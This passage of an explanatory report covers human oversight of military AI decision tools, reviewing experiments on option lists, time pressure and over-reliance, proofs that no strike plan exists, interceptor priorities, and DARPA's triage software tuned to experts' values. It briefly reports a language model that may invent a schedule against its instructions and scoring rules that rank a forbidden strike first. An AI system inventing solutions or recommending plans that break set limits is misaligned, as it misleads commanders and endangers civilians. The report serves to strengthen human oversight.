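Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's battle-network programmes, has suggested keeping the software's tasks narrow so that people have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports his view that there is a "sweet point" between the complexity of the task and a person's ability to relate inputs to outputs. The experiments have been moving away from that point as their tasks have expanded from matching a weapon to a target to making plans that combine aircraft, ships, satellites and cyber operations. Battle managers most need help with these complex problems but have the least intuition for checking the software's answers to them.

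The Air Force could measure the catch rate in a future sprint by planting errors, as in the test suggested earlier for target reviewers. It would mix faulty options, such as an infrared weapon under cloud or a tanker that is too far away, with good ones. Some crews would get ten options and others 300, and the time allowed would also vary. The good options are needed because a crew that rejected everything would catch every fault but never act. According to Henley, the Air Force's software already shows developers and operators measurements of each trial in real time, so it could display the number of missed faults beside the seconds saved.

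## Experiments on how many options to show and how long to allow

The DASH tools could produce 6,000 solutions in an hour, but the Air Force has not published how many of them a crew should see. Researchers have studied this on a smaller scale, with volunteers who chose among a few actions or worked against a timer. The evidence suggests that a short list helps if the right option is on it, and that people in a hurry often follow more of the software's mistakes.

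### Six actions, only one of which works

In *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), 274 people recruited online oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos, alongside readings such as altitude, wind speed and battery level. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a problem, such as an obstacle, bad weather or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had up to seven seconds to pick one. They then learned whether the drone had crashed.

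A simulated AI left all six actions open for some participants, and for others it greyed out all but four, two or one. On each of the first nine flights, only one action would save the drone, and the AI never greyed it out. The researchers made every action on the tenth flight lead to a crash so that all participants would experience at least one, and they left that flight out of the accuracy scores.

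Participants with one open action made more correct decisions than any other group and made them faster. They also felt less autonomous than any other group and found the task less meaningful than participants with two or six actions. Motivation did not differ significantly between the groups.

The loss of autonomy grew with experience. On a seven-point scale, the estimated gap in autonomy between people with one action and people with six was 0.45 points after the first flight and 0.88 after the ninth, with most of the growth in the first five flights. The gap in meaningfulness grew from 0.31 to 0.71. These changes occurred within about ten minutes of work, so the experiment can't show whether someone who did the job for months would become more discouraged or get used to it.

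Accuracy with two, four and six open actions did not differ significantly, even though random guessing would be right half the time with two actions and a sixth of the time with six. The likely reason is that the incorrect actions in the shorter lists were the ones people in an earlier study had picked most often, so cutting the list from six to two mostly removed actions that few people would have chosen anyway. Practice may have mattered too, since in one analysis people with six actions began about 15 percentage points behind people with two and had almost caught up by the ninth flight.

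Among participants who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions, by about five percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. This could mean that autonomy improves decisions, or just that people who are doing well feel in control.

### When the only open option is wrong

The advantage of a single option depends on the perfect AI. If the AI offers one action and it is wrong, a participant who has seen the obstacle and knows what to do cannot do it. A simple formula shows the trade-off:

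accuracy = chance that the right option is on the list × chance that the person picks it when it is there

In the drone experiment the list always included the right option, so a longer list could only lower the score. A hypothetical AI might rank the right option first 80% of the time and in its top two 95% of the time. A person who sees only the first choice, and always takes it, will be right 80% of the time. With two choices, a person who picks the right one nine times in ten when it is listed will be right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9), while someone who picks it seven times in ten will be right about 67% of the time. The best list length therefore depends on both the AI and the person using it.

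A person could also refuse the only option, but participants in the drone experiment had no reason to, because doing nothing crashed the drone too. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) report in *Don't blame me* that participants rejected every action in 44 of about 2,800 decisions. (Their counts for the separate groups add up to 50, but the share is below 2% either way.) This low rate is poor evidence about whether an officer would refuse a bad strike, since refusing one can save lives.

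*Don't blame me* is a further analysis of the same 274 people, not a replication. It found that participants with only one available action felt less morally responsible for a crash, and felt that they had understood it less and done less to cause it. Having two actions removed most of this effect. The researchers consider this promising but also risky, because a designer could add a useless second option to make people feel responsible without giving them any real influence. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice and argue that it should not count as human oversight.

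A larger experiment tested shortlists from an imperfect AI. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a wildfire. The AI gave each possible action a score between 0 and 1, and players could choose only actions that scored close to the best one. Apart from a small random adjustment, the rule was

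keep an action if its score ≥ best score − margin

With a margin of 0.1 and leading scores of 1.00, 0.96, 0.93 and 0.60, the player can choose from three actions. If the runner-up scores only 0.70, the player gets a single action. The list is therefore longer when the AI scores several actions close to the best one.

Players with these lists scored about 30% higher than people playing alone and over 2% higher than the AI alone. Much of the 30% gain probably came from the AI, which was far better at the game than unaided people. The 2% gain is more interesting because people improved on the AI's choices even though they could choose only from its lists.

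Straitouri and colleagues also developed an algorithm that finds a good margin by trying different values over many rounds and comparing the scores. A military could do something similar in simulations of fuel use or timing, though not easily for civilian harm.

No independent replication of the drone experiment appears to have been published by October 2026, but recent design workshops point in a similar direction. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concludes that too many options can overwhelm people, while too little autonomy can leave them feeling restricted and ineffective. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, one person who oversaw an AI's chats found a choice between two verdicts too restrictive, and another got around it by referring some cases to teaching assistants. These are the views of a few people, but an option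 to refer a decision to someone who knows the area would be useful in targeting too.

### Puzzles against a timer

Everyone in the drone experiment had the same seven seconds. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) varied both the time pressure and the kind of help in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants chose medicines for imaginary sick aliens by applying logical rules to their symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. An inferior medicine earned half a point, so the AI's own score was 70%.

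One group of participants had no AI. Another saw the AI's recommendation and a short explanation before answering, and a third saw them after giving an initial answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of these three conditions. Two clocks created time pressure. One timed the whole session, and the other timed the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when they ran out, though participants could take longer.

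The first experiment, with 159 people, switched the clocks on and off every five minutes. This was a poor way to isolate their effect, because people kept working fast after the clocks disappeared. If target reviewers do the same, they could keep hurrying their checks after a rush has ended.

The second experiment therefore gave each of 316 people either clocks throughout or no clocks at all. In this table the first figure in each cell is without clocks and the second is with them:

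| Help from the AI | Average score | Seconds per puzzle | Share of wrong or inferior advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice before answering | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Random mix | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

When they were timed, people who saw the AI's advice first followed significantly more of its poor recommendations. People who had to answer before seeing the advice took 14 seconds longer per puzzle but followed 44% of the poor recommendations instead of 59%. The two groups' average scores were still similar, since only 40% of recommendations were poor. The difference therefore affected about six answers in every hundred, and some of those earned half a point anyway. In targeting, six wrong approvals in a hundred would matter a great deal.

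The table also shows a risk in simply removing the AI. People working without it under the time limits scored only 51%, well below the AI alone.

Swaroop and colleagues split participants into two equal groups by how often they followed poor advice. The group that followed it less often, the "not-overreliers", scored higher than both the AI alone and people without AI, while the other group did not outscore both. This comparison is partly circular, because people who copy more mistakes will score lower. But people's behaviour in the first ten minutes predicted their behaviour in the last ten, and the groups still differed in much the same way when the researchers sorted people by the first half of the experiment and scored them on the second.

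The two groups also benefited from different kinds of help. On hard puzzles under time pressure, over-reliers scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that a force could use exercises to identify reviewers who copy the software's mistakes, and have them record their own judgement before they see the software's. Personality questionnaires would probably not identify them, because the study found only weak, non-significant links between personality and over-reliance.

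Other research is mixed on how time affects reliance on AI. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people usually relied on the AI less when they had less time to revise an initial answer. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) summarise several studies as showing that having enough time after receiving advice makes people less likely to follow it blindly. Both effects could be real, because rushed people may keep an answer they already have but take the AI's if they have none.

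### Cadets with four seconds to decide on an attack

A task about alien medicine is very different from a decision to kill someone. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, tested 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels. They expected time pressure to make people rely more on the AI and so change their decisions. Earlier experiments gave this some support. In a 2022 experiment by Rieger and Manzey, people screening luggage performed worse with 4.5 seconds per X-ray than with 9, and agreed with many of the software's mistakes. In 2024, Tatasciore and Loft found that people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

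The cadets and officers played drone operators who had to decide whether to attack a group of enemies. An attack was clearly justified in some scenarios and clearly wrong in others. In the "moral" scenarios, an attack would probably harm civilians or infrastructure, but holding back could endanger allied troops. Participants had 15 seconds in some blocks and 4 in others. They made decisions both with and without AI advice, which appeared after they had reviewed the scenario.

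Participants attacked in 96% of the clearly justified scenarios, 2% of the clearly wrong ones and 60% of the moral ones. The paper reports a significant effect on the attack rate only for the type of scenario, not for the time limit or the AI. The results therefore don't support the central prediction, although the paper never says so directly.

This null result doesn't show that four seconds are enough. The published statistics imply that the analysis covered only about 28 people, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The average attack rate could also stay the same while individual decisions changed, for example if the AI's advice led participants to add ten attacks and drop ten others. The paper does not report how often the advice was wrong or how often participants followed it, and both are needed to measure over-reliance.

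People did feel less responsible with AI and with less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating fell from 75 without AI to 69 with it, and from 73 with 15 seconds to 71 with four. In the moral scenarios, the shorter limit lowered it from 74 to 70. People can feel less responsible for a decision they would have made anyway, so Salatino and colleagues go too far in taking the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that it leads to over-reliance. The drops are also small, though it is worrying that feelings of responsibility seemed particularly sensitive to time pressure in the moral scenarios.

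### Nine reports instead of one

Giving people more information about each option can add to their load, even if it is meant to make up for a bad list. About ten years ago, 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory took part in a command-and-control simulation in which they sent units to capture targets on a map. Depending on the round, they received one, five or nine reports of each target's position. Each report was right half the time and otherwise off by one square, so people could often work out the target's position by combining several.

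A program that combined the reports perfectly was much faster with five or nine reports than with one. People took about 19 seconds per target with one report and 21 with five or nine, a difference small enough to be chance. The extra reports didn't help people decide faster, even though they were all relevant and stayed on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them.

In a second experiment, 28 pairs of volunteers divided the job. One partner read the intelligence and the other moved the units. Some pairs saw only what their own role needed, and in others both partners saw everything. Seeing everything did not make them significantly faster, and it lowered two ratings on a four-point scale:

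- **Awareness of the situation** was 3.0 with everything visible and 3.3 with only the information for one's own role.
- **Trust in the partner** was 3.4 with everything visible and 3.8 otherwise.

These were participants' own ratings, so the awareness score may partly measure confidence. People who could watch their partner's work may have second-guessed it more. Second-guessing isn't always bad in targeting, where a second person is supposed to question the first, but it takes attention away from the second person's own task.

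The second experiment also used two sources of reports, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs took about 11 seconds per target with correct reliability labels, 13 with no labels and 17 when the labels were swapped. Only the slowdown from the swapped labels was statistically clear. The order of a ranked list is a similar signal of which options to take seriously, so a misleading order could be worse than no ranking.

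Software is better suited than a tired officer to combining many reports. For example, a planning tool could use a weapon's seeker type and the local forecast to show one warning, "this weapon may not detect the target through cloud", instead of adding two more columns to a table.

### Four ways to shorten a list

None of these experiments compared different ways of shortening the same long list, so the choice between them depends mostly on argument.

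- **Keep the top-ranked options.** This is quick and easy to explain. But small variations on a good plan score almost as well as the plan itself, so they fill the list. A margin like the one in the wildfire game has the same problem.
- **Remove options that break fixed limits.** This is the filter suggested earlier for the DASH options. Game-playing programs use the same method, called action masking, to exclude moves that the rules forbid. One mistyped limit can remove good plans.
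- **Group near-duplicates.** This lets the reader judge similar plans together, as in the DASH example. One participant in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* asked for grouping, to help direct attention.
- **Keep options that differ in kind.** The software picks the best plan, then looks for others that score well and are unlike those already on the list. This preserves alternatives, but it can also fill places with plans that nobody should choose.

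The last method needs a rule for trading quality against variety. A common type of rule gives each remaining plan the value

value = score − penalty × similarity to the closest plan already chosen

Suppose the best plan scores 0.94 and the penalty is 0.5. A near-copy with a score of 0.93 and a similarity of 0.98 to the best plan has an adjusted score of 0.93 − 0.49 = 0.44. A different plan with a score of 0.70 and a similarity of 0.2 has an adjusted score of 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, so it takes second place.

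As Talbert warns, a commander can't weigh an option that the software has removed without telling anyone. With any of these methods, the software should therefore keep the full list available and give the reason for each removal.

### Three hundred plans for one radar

In a hypothetical case, an enemy air-defence radar stands on a truck beside a row of houses. Software produces 300 plans and ranks them by speed and likelihood of destroying the radar. A commander shown only the top three can choose only whether the bomb falls at 14:02, 14:03 or 14:04, because all three plans send the same type of aircraft with the same bomb. Each plan would probably kill four civilians.

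A better tool would first remove the 90 plans that need too much fuel or cross closed airspace. It would then group the other 210 by method, timing and expected harm, and someone would add the option of not striking:

| Option | Best rank | Plans in the group | Expected civilian deaths | Result and main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb the radar now | 1 | 120 | 4 | Destroys it |
| Hit it now with a small missile | 41 | 55 | 2 | Disables it for some weeks |
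| Jam it while friendly aircraft pass | 97 | 25 | 0 | Blinds it for an hour, but puts the jamming aircraft at risk |
| Bomb it tonight, after it leaves the houses | 138 | 10 | 0 | Destroys it, unless the drone loses track of it |
| Do not strike | – | – | 0 | Friendly aircraft have to take a longer route |

At a minute per line, the commander can read this in five minutes. Reading all 300 plans would take five hours, and reading the top 40 would take 40 minutes and show only ways to bomb the radar now. The commander may still choose the first line, for instance because the radar is guiding missiles at an aircraft that cannot turn back, but can now see that waiting until tonight would avoid the four deaths.

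How a tool groups plans matters as much as how it ranks them. If the tool had grouped plans only by weapon, it would have put the plan to bomb tonight with the 120 plans to bomb immediately, and the commander would probably have missed it. Staff should decide in advance which differences always require a separate line. Expected civilian harm, timing and reversibility are good candidates.

A varied list also needs to exclude pseudo-choices, so the tool can drop any plan that is worse than another on at least one measure and no better on the rest. "Do not strike" should stay on the list even if it fails this test, because the estimates for the other options may be wrong. Its drawbacks should be described as realistically as those of every other option. Hardly anyone in the drone experiment rejected every action, which meant a certain crash. Here, rejecting every strike means a longer flight,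 which a commander might well accept.

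## When no option is acceptable: unsolvable plans and triage

The commander facing the radar could always send friendly aircraft by a longer route instead of striking. In other cases every alternative is bad, or the software finds none. DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), a call for proposals from the Pentagon's research agency, lists "too many or too few options" among the things that make a decision difficult.

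### Four ways to run out of options

A staff that cannot see an acceptable plan may be in any of four situations:

| Situation | Invented example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| No plan meets the requirements | Every weapon is out of range until after the target leaves | A different objective, time or weapon |
| Every plan breaks a rule or sacrifices something vital | The only bomb that can destroy a bunker would also wreck a clinic | Refusing, or a decision by someone with the authority to choose between losses |
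| A plan exists, but nobody can find or check it in time | A workable route lies among millions that the program has not yet examined | More time, or a safe default |
| The software has missed a plan | A ship within range is absent from the database | Better data, or a person who knows about the ship |

There may be no acceptable option because every weapon is out of range, or because the only plan that would work would do forbidden harm, such as wrecking a clinic. If staff have entered that harm as a fixed limit, software treats the two cases alike because no plan passes in either. Some harms have no such limit. If a medic can save only one of two soldiers, software would classify both plans as feasible, even though a soldier dies under each.

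Software that always returns its top-ranked option hides all four situations, because some plan ranks first even when every plan is bad. If nothing works, the top plan is the one that fails least badly. If time has run out, it is the best plan found so far, and if the ship is missing from the database, it is the best plan without the ship. The screen looks the same each time, so the commander can't tell whether to change the objective, refuse, wait or look for a missing ship.

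### A launcher under cloud until 14:00

In an invented case, a missile launcher is parked near some houses at noon. Intelligence officers expect it to leave at 13:30, and forecasters expect cloud until 14:00. The mission has two weapons. A small bomb has an infrared seeker and needs a clear sky, a requirement that some DASH 2 software failed to account for. A large bomb works through cloud, but staff expect it to kill nine civilians, and current orders allow no more than two.

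Suppose the software ranks plans with a score that treats the limit as a penalty:

score = 100 × chance of destroying the launcher − 10 × expected deaths above the limit

If the large bomb is certain to work, it scores 100 − 10 × 7 = 30. The small bomb, dropped through cloud with a 5% chance of success, scores 5, and not striking scores 0. The large bomb therefore ranks first, even though that plan is forbidden. Doubling the penalty to 20 per death would lower its score to −40, but the top recommendation would then be to drop the small bomb through cloud beside the houses. A limit that nobody using the software may exceed should be applied as a filter, like the one suggested for the DASH options, rather than included in the score.

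Here the filter leaves nothing except not striking, because six requirements and facts conflict:

| Requirement or fact | Where it comes from | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the launcher before it leaves at 13:30 | The commander's objective and an intelligence estimate | Yes, the commander can wait for another opportunity |
| Use one of the two assigned weapons | The staff's allocation | Yes, staff can request another weapon |
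| The small bomb needs a clear sky | The design of its seeker | No |
| Cloud lasts until 14:00 | A forecast | Only if a newer report says so |
| The large bomb would kill nine civilians | The staff's estimate | Only on new evidence |
| At most two expected civilian deaths | The orders in force | The software must not loosen it |

Neither bomb can be used, so the commander does not strike. The small one would have to arrive both after 14:00 and before 13:30, and the large one is ruled out because nine exceeds the limit of two. The commander can have a drone follow the launcher in case it stops somewhere safer under a clear sky, or ask for a third weapon that works through cloud, stays within the limit and can arrive in time.

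A higher commander may have the authority to set a different limit after reassessing this case, but the software should not offer that as a way to make a plan work. It also should not lower the estimate of nine by assuming that the residents have gone out. A plan within the limit can still be unacceptable, because even two deaths can be excessive if the launcher matters little.

### Proving that no plan exists

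A person can check two bombs and a clock by hand, but larger problems have too many combinations and need a program.

Another program can easily check a plan by running through it step by step. But when a planner reported that no plan existed, users used to have to trust it, as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert point out in *Inductive Certificates of Unsolvability for Domain-Independent Planning*. They developed certificates of unsolvability that an independent program can verify, and showed that many existing planning methods can produce them with a manageable amount of extra work.

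Eriksson (2019) describes the main idea. The certificate identifies a set of situations that includes the starting point, that no action can leave, and that contains no success. For the launcher, the set could be "the launcher is intact, and it is either still there under cloud or already gone". The verifier checks three things:

1. **The start is in the set.** At noon the launcher is there, under cloud.
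2. **Nothing permitted leads out of it.** Under cloud, the small bomb cannot find the launcher and the rules exclude the large one. Waiting leads only to 13:30, when the launcher leaves. The sky clears half an hour too late.
3. **The set contains no success.** The launcher is intact in every situation in it.

If all three hold, no sequence of permitted actions can destroy the launcher. The verifier doesn't have to repeat the planner's search, but its work grows with the size of the certificate, so a very large one may still take too long to check.

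### From a proof to an explanation

*Explainable Planning* (2017) notes that a proof that no plan exists does not yet explain why. A commander needs to know which requirements clash, and constraint solving, the branch of computing that looks for values satisfying a list of conditions, has a precise way to find them. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) defines a minimal unsatisfiable subset as a set of conditions that

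- has no solution, and
- gains a solution if any single condition is removed.

A simple method is to remove one condition at a time and search again. If a plan appears, the condition goes back in; otherwise it was irrelevant and stays out. Suppose the launcher problem also required the aircraft to land with spare fuel. Removing that condition still produces no plan, so it stays out. Without the 13:30 deadline, the small bomb works at 14:00, so the deadline goes back in. Testing every condition this way leaves the six lines in the table. With 40 conditions, the method would take 40 searches, some of which may be slow.

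This guarantees that every part of the conflict is necessary, but a shorter conflict may exist. *Using Small MUSes to Explain How to Solve Pen and Paper Puzzles* (2021) explains that a problem can have many such conflicts of different sizes. Finding the smallest is much harder, so most tools return one that is small enough. That should be enough for a commander, who can read six lines about as easily as five.

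The same mathematics can be used to find repairs. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) describes minimal correction sets, which are sets of conditions whose removal makes the problem solvable, with none removed unnecessarily. In the launcher case, removing any one of the six lines is enough, so by the mathematics alone, deleting the limit on civilian deaths is as good a repair as waiting.

Somebody therefore has to mark in advance what is fixed. *Finding Counterfactual Explanations through Constraint Relaxations* (2022) uses a definition that does this. It divides a problem into background conditions B, which always hold, and other conditions F, which may be dropped. A relaxation is any part R of F for which

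B and R together have a solution.

If the civilian-harm limit, the bomb's need for clear sky and the current estimates are in B, only the deadline and the choice of weapons remain in F. The software can then propose waiting or requesting another weapon, but it cannot propose accepting nine deaths. This protection depends on who can edit the list, and it offers little if an operator in a hurry can move the limit from B to F.

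A problem can also contain several conflicts. Suppose the airspace over the launcher is closed to all aircraft until 13:45. Waiting for a later opportunity would avoid both the cloud and the closure, whereas another air-dropped weapon would avoid only the cloud. Software should therefore offer repairs that resolve every conflict, not just the first it finds. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (2026) presents a tool that does this through a language model. Users choose which goals to enforce, and if no plan can meet them all, the tool lists sets of goals they could drop to make a plan possible. The instructions to the language model state that it does not know the plan and that nothing can be rescheduled. This discourages it from inventing a solution, although such models do not always follow instructions.

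Other researchers have looked for explanations closer to the way people think. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) calls certificates "not very satisfying as explanations" and reviews two alternatives. One is an "excuse", a change to the situation that would have made a plan possible. The other relaxes the problem until a plan exists, then looks for something that plan needs but the original problem rules out. In the launcher example, this would be a clear view of the launcher before it leaves.

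*Why Couldn't You do that?* (2019) similarly builds its explanations from subgoals, because people tend to break plans down that way, and includes a user study testing whether such explanations are useful. A test for targeting would need to put officers under time pressure, give them a mix of solvable and unsolvable problems, and count how often they stop searching when they should, change a requirement they are allowed to change, or choose a forbidden plan anyway.

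### What the proof takes for granted

In *Certified Unsolvability in Classical Planning*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert explain that a planner may still contain bugs, but a valid certificate shows that those bugs did not corrupt this particular answer. The certificate does not show that the planner was given the right problem.

If the database omits a ship, the software can correctly prove that no plan exists without that ship. If someone types a flight time of 90 minutes instead of 9, the proof will be valid but useless. The opposite error, finding a plan when none is acceptable, is more dangerous. A model that ignores cloud finds a plan for the small bomb and reports no conflict. A model that lists a school as a military compound, as the US database did in Minab, can find that a strike meets every limit.

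The report that no plan exists should therefore show the facts it depends on, how old they are, and how much each would have to change for a plan to become possible. For the launcher, that might be "possible if the sky clears 35 minutes earlier than forecast", which allows five minutes for the strike. If forecasters give that a one-in-five chance, staff can keep a lawful option open, without bombing through cloud, by preparing the small bomb and checking the sky again at 13:20.

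The software should also distinguish between "no plan exists" and "no plan found yet." Staff can stop searching and review the requirements if no plan exists, but when the search is unfinished, they may do better to let the program run for another five minutes, or to hold fire if they don't have that long.

### When doing nothing also costs lives

Holding fire is a good default in most attacks. If a launcher drives away, for example, the force may find it again. The consequences of holding fire are worse if the launcher is about to fire on a town, and that threat can affect how much expected harm from a strike counts as excessive. But the threat doesn't make every strike lawful, and the commander can still refuse to strike.

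Missile defence is different. Suppose ten missiles are heading for inhabited places and the defenders have six interceptors. Software can prove by counting that no plan stops all ten. Doing nothing lets all ten through, while firing the six interceptors at six different missiles stops about five on average if each interceptor succeeds four times in five. The useful response is to replace the goal of stopping every missile with one that six interceptors can partly achieve.

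That goal requires political and military leaders to set priorities before an attack, as suggested for the limits on Patriot's automatic fire. They have to decide which places to defend first and whether to keep some interceptors for later. Automatic engagement can then follow those priorities, but firing is a safe default only if the tracks are really missiles, which they were not in the two Patriot shootdowns of 2003.

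How leaders express the priorities matters. Suppose one missile is heading for a hospital with 100 people in it and another for a block of flats with 50, and two interceptors are left. One interceptor stops a missile 80% of the time, and two stop it 96% of the time. For simplicity, suppose also that a missile that gets through kills everyone in the building.

| Use of the two interceptors | Expected deaths in the hospital | Expected deaths in the flats | Total |
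|---|---|---|---|
| Both protect the hospital | 4 | 50 | 54 |
| One protects each building | 20 | 10 | 30 |

A strict rule of "hospital first" would lead to 24 more deaths on average than a rule that minimises expected deaths. But the second rule also has victims, because a city would take priority over a village in every attack. Neither rule is simply correct, so whoever chooses between them should be able to defend the choice publicly, at least in general terms. They also need to keep the chosen rule up to date, since a hospital that has been evacuated should no longer come first.

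### In the Moment: software that copies an expert's priorities

A medic with more casualties than they can treat at once faces the same kind of shortage. Triage means sorting patients by priority, and experienced medics often disagree about it. A triage decision may have several defensible answers, like the problems with "no perfect answer" that the Air Force turned to around its July 2026 sprint. DARPA's In the Moment programme studies whether people would hand such decisions to software that shares their priorities.

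DARPA wanted software that could make difficult decisions alone, and it excluded proposals that needed a person to approve or supervise them. One of its motivating examples is a small unit whose members have little medical training. Another is a field hospital whose commander tunes the software to their own judgement and would probably be accountable for its decisions.

Developers usually test software against known right answers, which triage often lacks. DARPA therefore proposed to base trust on whether the software decides as a trusted person would. The method has four steps:

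1. **Profile the experts.** Trusted medics choose between patients or actions in a series of scenarios. Their choices reveal attributes such as their tolerance of risk.
2. **Tune the software.** Developers adjust it to match the profile of a group or, in the programme's second phase, one person.
3. **Score the match.** An alignment score, typically from 0 to 1, measures how close the software's choices are to the profile.
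4. **Offer the decision.** Medical professionals see the choices of the tuned software and of an untuned baseline, without knowing which is which, and say which they would delegate to.

Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, an account by one of the contractors, explains how its version makes a choice. A language model rates how strongly each option expresses an attribute, and a separate calculation picks the option closest to the target:

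distance = |option's rating − expert's rating|

Suppose an expert's profile puts the importance of a patient's moral responsibility at 0.8. If treating an injured thief first rates 0.1 and treating the person who tried to stop the thief first rates 0.9, the software selects the second option because its rating is closer to the expert's (a distance of 0.1 rather than 0.7). In a similar demonstration in *ALIGN* (2025), the baseline selected the thief because the thief's injuries were worse, but software set to prioritize "moral desert" selected the other patient for having more "moral merit".

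The separate calculation helps because the untuned model tended to choose answers that rate high on moral attributes, according to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), which presents Kitware's method. Instructing a model to adopt a different profile worked poorly for people who rate low on those attributes, while the distance calculation worked about equally well for people who rate high and people who rate low. Combining attributes is harder, and on a test with five attributes unrelated to medicine, the instructed model did no better than chance. Real casualties also raise several issues at once, whereas each scenario in the earlier triage dataset from *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) is designed to test one attribute.

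### Whether people trust software that agrees with them

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test with 263 civilians, recruited online, who had no medical training. They made four triage decisions and then judged a simulated decision-maker that had made the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high when the choices matched.

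The effect of explanations was less clear. People who got none tended to trust the decision-maker less than people who could open one by pressing a button, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues estimate that showing an explanation instead of none raised the odds of higher trust by about 48% among people who disagreed with the decision and 11% among those who agreed. They suggest the opposite pattern, that explanations help most when people already agree, but the estimates are too uncertain to support either conclusion.

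In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues report the latest results, which come from 64 military medical staff, mostly combat medics. The evaluation team measured four attributes: how far each person favoured patients who were not to blame for the situation, patients from their own unit, their own safety, and searching for more casualties over treating those already found. Participants then judged software that matched these preferences well, matched them badly or had no tuning.

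When they had to delegate to either the matched software or the baseline, they chose the matched software 85% of the time. DARPA's goal for the first phase had been 60%. Its call lists the second-phase goal as 85% in one place and 80% in another. The link between alignment and trust was much weaker, with a correlation of about 0.22, so alignment accounted for only about 5% of the variation in trust ratings. DARPA had hoped for 0.3 and then 0.5 on a related measure.

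The 85% is a preference between two programs. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes the target as the proportion of human decisions delegated to AI, but a medic who prefers one program to another might not want either to decide alone. In an experiment on everyday dilemmas, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026, *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*) let 121 people reject all the AI advisers on offer, although each adviser shared their values in its decisions, its reasons or both. The share who rejected them all rose from 12% when the AI would only advise to 38% when it would act for them. Medics under fire might be more willing to let an AI decide, since the alternative may be no care, but DARPA's forced choice cannot measure that.

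British medics have since tried the same methods. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026 by the UK's defence laboratory, Dstl, describes trials held in October 2025 but gives no results. Participants made triage decisions on a computer and in virtual reality, then decided whether to delegate to a "medic" whose priorities did or did not match their own. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI, so the trials could isolate the effect of shared priorities but could not measure any reluctance to hand life-and-death decisions to a machine.

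According to Kitware, the second phase of the American programme began in April 2025 and extends the work to cybersecurity, where software has to weigh, for example, keeping data secret against keeping a system running.

### Objections to copying one person's values

A decision can match a medic's values and still be wrong. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons may put one wounded soldier ahead of another. A medic may favour their own unit without noticing, and software tuned to that medic would do so every time. When participants in the British trials chose between a patient from a similar military background and another patient, the injuries were comparable, so medical need did not determine the choice. In the thief example, the tuned software overrode a clear difference in medical need.

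The patients also have no say in the profile. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews concerns that a small group could embed its values in powerful AI that affects people who do not share them. Triage software is a modest case, but DARPA's example of a few experts setting the standard for an entire force raises the same concern. A bias in the software could affect patients wherever it is used, rather than only those in one medic's tent. Somebody also has to decide which attributes to measure. Opinio Juris' *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2024), which discusses In the Moment, stresses how much discretion DARPA's programme managers have, so a few officials may settle such questions long before a medic or patient sees the software.

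Shared values also do not guarantee good judgement. Software may weigh outcomes exactly as the medic does and still mistake a fatal wound for a minor one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) shows mathematically that even with identical values, a person should be willing to delegate *every* decision only if they completely trust the system's beliefs. Delegating a narrower set of decisions can require less trust, but a high alignment score still does not measure whether the software can assess a casualty's condition accurately.

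People who ask for advice may not want agreement. In an experiment by Park and colleagues, people seeking advice most often chose the AI that reasoned from their values but recommended the opposite decision. They may have wanted to see what they had overlooked. Software tuned to reproduce a commander's choice is a poor second opinion because it tends to repeat the commander's mistakes, just as five reviewers who all read the same database are a poor check on its errors.

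The strongest reply is that untuned software is not neutral. The baseline model already leaned towards values that came from its training and that no commander chose. A profile at least makes the values visible and lets the person who will answer for the decisions inspect them. This is a good argument for measuring the values in such software, but a weaker one for copying one person's values, because a force could measure the software against published medical rules or a panel that includes people outside the chain of command.

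Fixed background conditions, as in the launcher problem, would limit the damage. Medical need and the law would apply whatever the profile, and the expert's priorities would decide only between patients whom those rules rank equally. This separation would matter even more if anyone applied this method to targeting. Without it, a commander who gives little weight to civilian lives would get software that ranks strikes the same way, and would probably find its recommendations easy to trust.

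## Proposals for protecting human judgment at speed

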